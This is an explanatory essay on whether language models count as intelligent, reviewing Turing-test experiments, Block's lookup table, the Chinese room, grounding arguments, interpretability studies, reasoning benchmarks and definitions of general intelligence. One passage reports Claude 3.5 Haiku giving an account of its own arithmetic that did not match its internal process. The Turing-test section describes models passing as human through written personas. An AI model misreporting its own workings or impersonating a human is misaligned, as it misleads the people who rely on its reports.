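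| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

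An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Both the students and the online panel picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than that, and so more often than the real people it competed against. Both models would have passed the misquoted mark of 30 per cent even without the persona, and ELIZA would have come close, with 27 per cent from the online panel.

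The bottom rows count against reading the scores as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could write working computer code and discuss a novel, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received a few paragraphs about slang and shyness, which can hardly have doubled its intelligence. The interrogators also made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, and some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

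Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He also suggested, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models could appear human but were less able to "figure out what it would take", since they needed people to write the persona for them. A later test in Finland casts doubt on this second claim. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to a model and asked it to write the instructions itself. It produced a brief for an ordinary Finn who forgets details, avoids lists and does not understand everything too quickly. ChatGPT 5.2 then used that brief in 36 games in Finnish, which had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

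The researchers had expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. But colloquial Finnish misled the judges, who cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in two. Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts by subtracting wrong ones from right ones and dividing by the total, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 1/36, or about 0.03. With so few games, the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.36, so the judges may have had some ability to spot the model, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

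Wellyanto and colleagues went on to test whether a system could imitate a particular researcher, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the system over a friend who was also imitating the researcher in seven of ten rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

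Passing the test therefore shows that a machine can pass for human in typed conversation, for minutes and perhaps for an hour, with judges who have no special training. That takes a great deal of knowledge about how people talk, and no program in 2000 could do it. But impersonation is a specialised skill, and we don't rank people's intelligence by it. An intelligent machine that wrote like a machine would also fail the test.

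### Three claims that cannot all be true

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, offers a neat way of sorting the positions. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models do not think.

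The three claims cannot all be true. People who accept the argument from behaviour reject the third. Feser and Searle reject the first. Others reject the second, saying that the tests so far have been too easy.

The claims conflict only if "pass" means the same thing in the first two, and in practice it often doesn't. If passing means getting through five minutes of small talk, the second claim is true, but we have little reason to believe the first. If it means getting through days of questioning by experts who keep setting unfamiliar problems, the first becomes much more plausible, but Jones and Bergen's results don't show whether the second is true. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying longer tests and expert judges. Someone who means the hard test in the first claim and the easy one in the second can consistently accept all three.

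Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, draws a similar line between "credulous" judges, who chat amiably, and "incredulous" ones, who probe. He thinks models pass with the first and fail with the second. His incredulous judge would look for a system that acts without prompting, remembers what people have told it, makes its own plans and cares about truth. He admits that models may already do some of these things by the time anyone reads the list. The larger difficulty is that he compares models with an "ideally" intelligent human who has most or all of the listed features. Many people we call intelligent are incurious or careless about the truth, so his incredulous judge applies a stricter standard than the ordinary one.

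Rapaport also holds that a judge can go only by a system's output, and that how the system produces it doesn't matter to whether it passes. He points out that, at bottom, a person only fires neurons, and nobody takes that as proof that people don't think. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a language model as mere statistics. However, it leaves open whether some ways of producing good answers are so empty that anything using them would not count as intelligent.

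### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described one. Suppose that the test lasts an hour. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation of that length in which one party comes across as a sensible person, and stores them all. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine searches its store for a conversation that begins with exactly that remark, and prints the reply it finds there.
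3. The judge types something else. The machine searches for a conversation that begins with everything so far, and prints the next reply.
4. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine's answers are always sensible. If the judge tells it a name, it can use the name forty minutes later, because the stored conversation it is following does so. It can also make a mistake and accept correction. But it only matches strings of characters, and Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. He attributed the intelligence in the conversation to the programmers. If he is right, two systems could behave identically throughout the test though only one was intelligent, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside it.

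Nobody could build it. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about what some language models have used, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens, which is roughly 750 English words. With 50,000 choices at each of 1,000 positions, the number of possible strings is

50,000^1,000 = (5 × 10^4)^1,000 = 5^1,000 × 10^4,000 ≈ 10^699 × 10^4,000 = 10^4,699.

The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each position, 10^1,000 strings would remain. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, but if the judge contributes half the tokens, it must still prepare for 50,000^500, or about 10^2,349, possibilities.

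Whether this answers Block depends on how one reads the test. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* treats it as an influential attempt to define intelligence. If it is a definition, the size of the machine doesn't matter, as Maudlin also says. The machine is a coherent counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence just is the capacity for such behaviour.

If good conversation is only evidence of intelligence, the size of the lookup table matters a great deal, because no physical system, including a model with a trillion weights, can store more than a tiny fraction of it. A system that answers sensibly over a wide and unpredictable range of questions must therefore work out most of its answers by a more compact method. That rules out pure lookup but not every other kind of trickery, since a system can still have memorised the questions on a well-known exam.

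Maudlin draws the opposite lesson, writing that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output "need not be bigger than the visible universe". But he assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The lookup table shows only that one method, storing other people's answers, does not count as intelligence.

The ordinary idea of intelligence already excludes borrowed success, and Block's machine only looks up prepared answers in an impossibly large table. An intelligent system's success must be its own, though the system need not work as a brain does. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that language models fail even this condition, since the intelligence lies in the people whose writing the software aggregates. That argument is convincing where a model repeats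 a known solution, but much less so where it solves a problem that nobody had solved in writing. Determining which is happening in a given case requires evidence about what goes on inside models.

Another contributor proposed a more demanding condition, that the agent must do one thing in order to achieve another and represent the first as a means to the second. The lookup table fails because it has no representation of any aim. The contributor saw no barrier in principle to a language-model agent meeting this condition, and did not think the question of consciousness had to be settled first.

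### The Chinese room

Searle published his own counterexample in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which to the people outside are excellent answers. Searle's point is that the man is doing exactly what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word. In later writings he put the argument in steps:

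1. Programs are purely formal. They specify operations on symbols by their shape alone, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which he calls semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough by itself to produce semantics.

So running a program is never enough by itself to give something a mind. The story of the room is meant to support the third step.

Many computer scientists answered with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook, the baskets and his notes, understands Chinese. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and nobody claimed that the processor understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

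That answer is weaker than it looks. If the man has memorised rules rich enough to hold any conversation, his head contains two sets of abilities, one for English and one for Chinese, that barely communicate. If he is asked in English what he had for breakfast, he will say eggs, but if he is asked in Chinese, the rules may produce an answer about rice porridge that he can't read. His reports in English are evidence only about the English set. Searle found it absurd to say that the Chinese set amounts to an understanding of its own, but he did not prove that it doesn't.

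Real systems also raise the question of which thing deserves the credit. A contributor at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since one model may be carrying on thousands of conversations at once. We can at least answer by convention, for instance by naming a particular model with its harness and notes, working on a particular job.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding, but a computer could gain it inside a robot with cameras and limbs, where the symbol for "hamburger" would have a regular connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless shapes, and that he would move the robot's arm without knowing it. He also remarked that anyone who gives this reply concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough without causal relations to the outside world. That is a fair point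 against anyone who thinks the program alone is sufficient. But his main answer again treats the man's lack of understanding as proof that the robot lacks it too, so it works only if the systems reply fails.

Tests of language models give the robot reply mixed support. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier imitation game among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but was unconvincing about fear. In their own Finnish games, questions that drew on the body and the physical surroundings did not help the judges.

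Searle's remaining defence was that simulating a thing is different from producing it. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and he thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains much as wetness depends on water. But simulating some things does produce them. A simulated addition gives a real sum, and a machine's translation is still a translation. We need to know whether intelligence is more like a storm or more like addition, and Searle's Chinese room thought experiment doesn't show which.

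### What each argument is about

Block's machine concerns intelligence directly. If it works, it shows that good conversation could exist without intelligence, whatever one thinks about meaning or consciousness.

Searle's room is about meaning, and he grants for the sake of argument that its behaviour is perfect. To conclude that the room isn't intelligent, we need the further premise that nothing is intelligent unless it grasps what its words mean. Feser makes that premise explicit by treating the grasp of concepts as part of intelligence. Most speakers would probably accept some version of it, but "grasp" has more than one sense. In a practical sense, it means seeing which facts matter and using words correctly in new situations, which the room as a whole does by stipulation. In another sense, it means the experience of understanding, which the man would have with English but lacks with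 Chinese. The story persuades largely because readers imagine being the man and find that experience missing.

Taken that way, the room is mainly an argument about consciousness. Turing had already answered a version of it from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone else thinks is to be that person. His reply leaves open whether machines can be conscious, but it shows that Jefferson was asking for something we never check in other people when we call them intelligent.

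## Whether the systems understand or only imitate

Searle argued that the man in the Chinese room could give perfect answers without understanding them. Many critics of language models make a claim that is easier to test. They hold that a model produces its output from statistical regularities in text, such as which words tend to follow which, without any grasp of what the text is about. If they are right, the model should make mistakes wherever familiar wording is a poor guide to the facts.

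The charge takes its popular name from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. Its text, they wrote, rests on no intention to communicate and no model of the world. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) notes that this was only one part of a wider case about the scale of training, the sources of the data and the harm that fluent machine text can do. People have since used the slogan as a full account of what models are, and as a full account it runs together several claims:

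- A model's words are not about anything, because the model has no access to meaning.
- A model has no world model, meaning an internal representation of how some part of the world works that it uses to reach its answers.
- A model does not reason. It reproduces the look of reasoning, and fails once a problem differs enough from those in its training.

A model's words could have meaning, it could contain a world model, or it could reason, and any one of these could be true without the others. Whether its words have meaning depends largely on what meaning requires, which philosophers of language dispute. Researchers can look for a world model inside the network and test reasoning with unfamiliar problems.

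### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually learns to predict the second islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it gets by with the kind of praise the second islander used to give. Then a bear attacks the first islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

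The argument behind the story is short:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually something outside language.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.

So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

The blog post *Polly Wants a Better Argument* objects that the whole argument depends on the definition in its first step. If a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words, then text contains a good deal of meaning. The third step is also doubtful, because what people write depends on what the world is like. A reader who had never seen a map could work out roughly where the cities lie from enough travellers' reports of journey times. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue more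 generally that a vocabulary holds thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out, such as number words, and that a powerful enough learner that has to predict text ends up with a compressed model of the world people write about. They recommend research on people born blind, who learn much about how things look from language. But blind people can attach other words to things they touch and hear, so their case shows that language can extend a vocabulary that already has some connection to the world, not that it can start one.

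The story also included a forecast, which has failed. Bender and Koller sent the islander's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later recalled that they also held that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Present models manage both easily. A defender can fairly answer that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas the models were trained on survival manuals, but the defender then concedes that text can teach a system what to do with a stick. The second step is also out of date, since many models now train on images as well as text, and on code that a computer runs and checks.

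### Borrowed meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A dictionary explains words with other words, so a reader who knew none of them could look things up forever without learning what any of them stood for. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models get round this problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already connected to the world.

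They put the relation between model and human knowledge in terms of sets. For a person in some situation *h*, let P_human(h) be the propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable human writing. Let P_AI(h) be the propositions that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which says that everything in the answer is also something the ideal person could have concluded. A hallucination, the usual name for a confident fabrication, is a proposition in the first set but not in the second. It may be true by accident.

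This account is useful for deciding when to trust an answer, but it explains understanding less well. A student who says only what an ideal reader of the textbooks could conclude might understand the subject perfectly or might have copied every word. Floridi and colleagues deny that the models understand for a separate reason, which is that the models have no direct access to the world. People have no direct access to the Roman Empire or the inside of the sun, and we still think some of them understand these things. But people do have direct access to much else, so the question is how much of it a mind needs before it can understand things it knows only secondhand.

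Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different reason for denying that language models' words have meaning. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a cricket bat, and everyone around her assumes she meant that. Most people would still judge what she said to be false, so her intention settles which meaning the word has. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else. They then argue that language models lack the required intentions, so nothing settles what their words mean.

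Other philosophers reply that a speaker can refer to things by deferring to other speakers. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, yet we refer to him by using his name as earlier speakers did, and perhaps models do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that speakers rarely defer in this way when they use ambiguous words; Sita, for example, was not deferring to anyone about the bat.

A model does, however, represent the two senses of "bat" differently. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that a model represents each word as a point in a many-dimensional space, and that the point moves with the context. The word "play" gets one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". In a story about a bat hanging by its feet from the curtain rail, the model's representation of "bat" will differ from the one in a cricket report, and the difference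 will affect how the model continues the story. Whether to call such a state an intention is close to a dispute about a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write. So even if their conclusion is correct, we may learn little from it about how a system would cope with an unfamiliar job.

### Reading and altering a network

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Researchers can record these lists and train a "probe", usually a simple weighted sum, to predict some fact from them, such as whether a sentence is about France. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, an auditor could work out customers' star signs from a bank's records even if the bank never uses star signs to decide on loans.

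Researchers find out what a network uses by altering its internal numbers while it runs. They might replace the pattern for France with the pattern for Japan and leave everything else alone. If the answer then changes from Paris to Tokyo, the network was using that pattern.

The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves. It was never shown the board or given the rules, but only about 0.01 per cent of the moves it predicted were illegal. Probes could read from the network's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The researchers then changed that state as if one disc had flipped, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves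 on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network cannot simply have remembered them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step in which the network represented Texas, which a stored link directly from Dallas to Austin would not have required. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the California one, the answer changed to Sacramento, according to a reviewer of the paper. So the model combined two facts to reach the answer, without writing either down.

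According to the summary of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model also plans when it writes verse, picking out possible rhyming words before it begins a line. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the candidates included "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found a satisfying explanation of the mechanism for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these well-studied cases don't show how the model works in general.

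Tests on other models in 2026 gave mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in three families of openly available models. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui altered that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, depended on it. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line. Probing alone would have suggested that all the models planned the rhyme.

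*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five sizes of the Chinese model Qwen-3. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", which requires having "accountant" ready in advance. Only models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently, and even the large ones did not shape the middle of a rhyming line to suit its ending. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The tests differ, which may account for some of the disagreement. Together, the results show that some language models look ahead on some tasks, but not that language models do so in general.

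### A good predictor with the wrong physics

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from a network that predicts the positions of planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

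They then asked whether it had found Newton's law of gravity, on which the force between the sun and a planet is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law, it should have needed very few examples to learn to output forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it one per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor. They trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was a cosine of a cosine of a single mass, and did not mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly yielded the correct law every time.

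They also tested Othello networks, whose top-ranked moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. But when they retrained one to output the whole board, the result often had some squares wrong yet allowed the same legal moves as the real board. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network can use a representation of the board to choose legal moves while keeping only the details it needs to do so.

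Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 tokens, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, its internal map of positions was rough, with a score of 0.86 out of 1. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise to make the network robust. Given the last 100 positions, it learned to encode the shapes of ellipses almost perfectly (0.998), much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When they restricted it to the last two positions, it encoded the gravitational force instead (0.999). Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next, so the restriction pushed the network towards those laws.

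So training on prediction can produce the right physics, but here it required researchers who already knew the answer to choose a design that suited it. The network that encoded ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so nothing in the training would have favoured Newton's physics. Liu and colleagues also only examined what their networks encoded, and did not alter the encoded force to check whether the predictions depended on it.

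These small networks were trained only on orbits, while language models are trained on text that includes Newton's physics, so the experiments are little guide to what any particular language model contains. They do show that accurate prediction is poor evidence for a deep model of the subject. It is some evidence for a shallower model. Kepler predicted the motion of the planets without a theory of gravity, and it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about them.

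### Apple's puzzles

The best-known support for the claim that models don't really reason came in June 2025 from a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, the solver ferries pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

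The team ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models' longer working helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for much more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that needed only 11. The researchers suspected that the web contains few examples of the larger crossings, which would suggest that the model relied on familiar cases.

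Within days, Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had scored zero on river crossings that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen's reply began partly as a joke and contained errors of its own, but his point about the crossings was right. He also objected that the models had to list every move within 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, that leaves room to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution to a large tower, models could write one.

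The length limit explains failures only on the largest towers, because the collapse began at smaller sizes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with towers of about eight disks, even when they could work in short stages.

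A sudden collapse need not mean that reasoning has stopped. Suppose that a solver gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a slip. Its chance of finishing a tower is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each move:

- five disks: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73 per cent
- eight disks: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8 per cent
- ten disks: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003 per cent

The solver is equally good at every move, but its score drops sharply as the puzzles grow. Most people would do no better without pencil and paper. Neither point explains why the models wrote less working on larger puzzles, or why the written method helped so little, and those remain Apple's most damaging findings.

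If small slips are the main problem, checking each move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small model choose one move at a time and took repeated votes on each. It completed a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers supplied the method and divided up the work, so the result concerns reliable execution, not the discovery of a solution.

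By late 2026 the leading models could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These jobs involve long chains of dependent steps, and the model has to find the method itself. They are only loosely comparable to Apple's test, because an agent can run its code, read the error messages and fix its mistakes, which the puzzle format ruled out. Lin argues that the whole system is the right thing to measure, since that is what people use, and Dertouzos's claim was also about computer systems. But finding out whether the language model itself can sustain a long argument still requires tests without such help.

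### Whether new proofs are recombination

Sceptics often accept that models produce impressive work but say they only recombine what people have written. New mathematics is a good test of this claim because mathematicians know which problems were open. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs, a checker scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades.

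If "recombine" means repeating solutions from the training text, these results refute the claim, because the training text did not contain the solutions. If it means putting known ideas together in new ways, the claim may well be true, but it is also true of most human mathematics, since every proof combines earlier definitions and theorems by accepted rules.

The checker alone is unlikely to explain the model's success at finding proofs, though a more careful sceptic might credit it. If the model combined steps blindly and left the checker to discard the failures, a proof of 100 steps with ten plausible choices at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. That is far too many to check, just as Block's lookup table has too many entries to build. For the search to end, the model must choose promising steps far more often than chance would, and this ability is a large part of what people mean by mathematical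 insight, whatever produces it.

Still, this evidence comes from mathematics, where results can be checked. Lin notes that search of this kind is weaker where the criteria for success are vague or in dispute, as they are in most practical decisions. Grounding also matters least in mathematics, because its objects, such as prime numbers, can't be seen or touched. A new proof is good evidence that a system can reason, but very little evidence about whether it understands what it is like to do something physical, such as carry a sofa up a staircase.

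### Understanding of an unfamiliar kind

The Dallas and Othello experiments suggest that the systems have internal processes that do some of what understanding does in people, such as linking one fact to another or keeping track of a changing situation. This makes it hard to maintain that they understand nothing, but it doesn't show that they understand things as we do. In Lin's view, models have a good deal of practical, or "functional", understanding but none of the embodied and experienced kind that people have.

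In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish levels of understanding, from forming a concept, to keeping track of facts, to finding a principle that ties many facts together. They think researchers have found mechanisms in language models that could support each level. But they observe that models tend to run several quite different mechanisms side by side, where a person would look for one.

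When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out only the last digit, using 6 plus 9 to get a 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

People also give mistaken accounts of how they think, but a pupil who can explain carrying has usually learned to carry, which is why teachers ask for an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to add and had separately learned how people describe adding, so its explanation would have given a teacher almost no evidence of how it got the sum.

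## Breadth of ability and its gaps

People who can add can usually also explain how they do it, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned these two abilities separately. When people call someone intelligent in the ordinary sense, they assume that abilities go together. A man who can name the weekday of any date in history but can't work out his change in a shop has a remarkable gift, but people hesitate to call him intelligent for it because they can infer so little from it about what else he can do.

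A person doesn't have to be good at everything to be intelligent. A surgeon who can't cook or read a map may still be highly intelligent, since we assume she could learn if she had to. In ordinary usage, then, intelligence requires a range of everyday abilities and some capacity to gain others, but usage doesn't fix how many. Anyone measuring breadth must decide which tasks count, how much each counts, and whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

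### Every task that a computer could set

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is

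Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
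- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ is the resulting score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter likewise wanted to reward agents that expect simple patterns.

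Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist is perfect in the most complex one and nearly useless in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weight × reward | Generalist's reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
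| 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Score | | | 0.017 | | 0.119 |

The generalist scores about seven times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

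The measure agrees with ordinary judgement so far, but not in every case. An agent that earned the full reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing anywhere else would score 0.125, more than the generalist. The full measure includes many environments of each length, so the complex ones together count for more than they do in this example, but one very simple task can still outweigh a great many hard ones.

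Nobody can calculate the full score, because proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments instead. The estimate would still depend on the programming language the testers chose. If the language had the specialist's game built in, the game might need only 2 bits and the other two environments 8 and 10. The specialist would then score about 0.250 and the generalist about 0.029. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

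*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. The razor works better as advice about what to believe than as a reason to give simple tasks more weight. Their measure departs furthest from the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" in how it might rate people. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. We learn the word "intelligent" from human examples, so a scale on which people did badly would be measuring something else, even if it were useful for comparing machines.

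### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points. The tasks include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, recognizing a shape after it has been rotated, and quickly choosing the larger of two numbers.

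| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

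These scores are old, but the project's page, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the results, still covered only these two models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also used the original figures. It notes that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones from the human list, including smell, touch and movement.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, observes that fixing the list in advance prevents a system from passing by excelling at a favourable subset. The audit also finds that the definition doesn't settle whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

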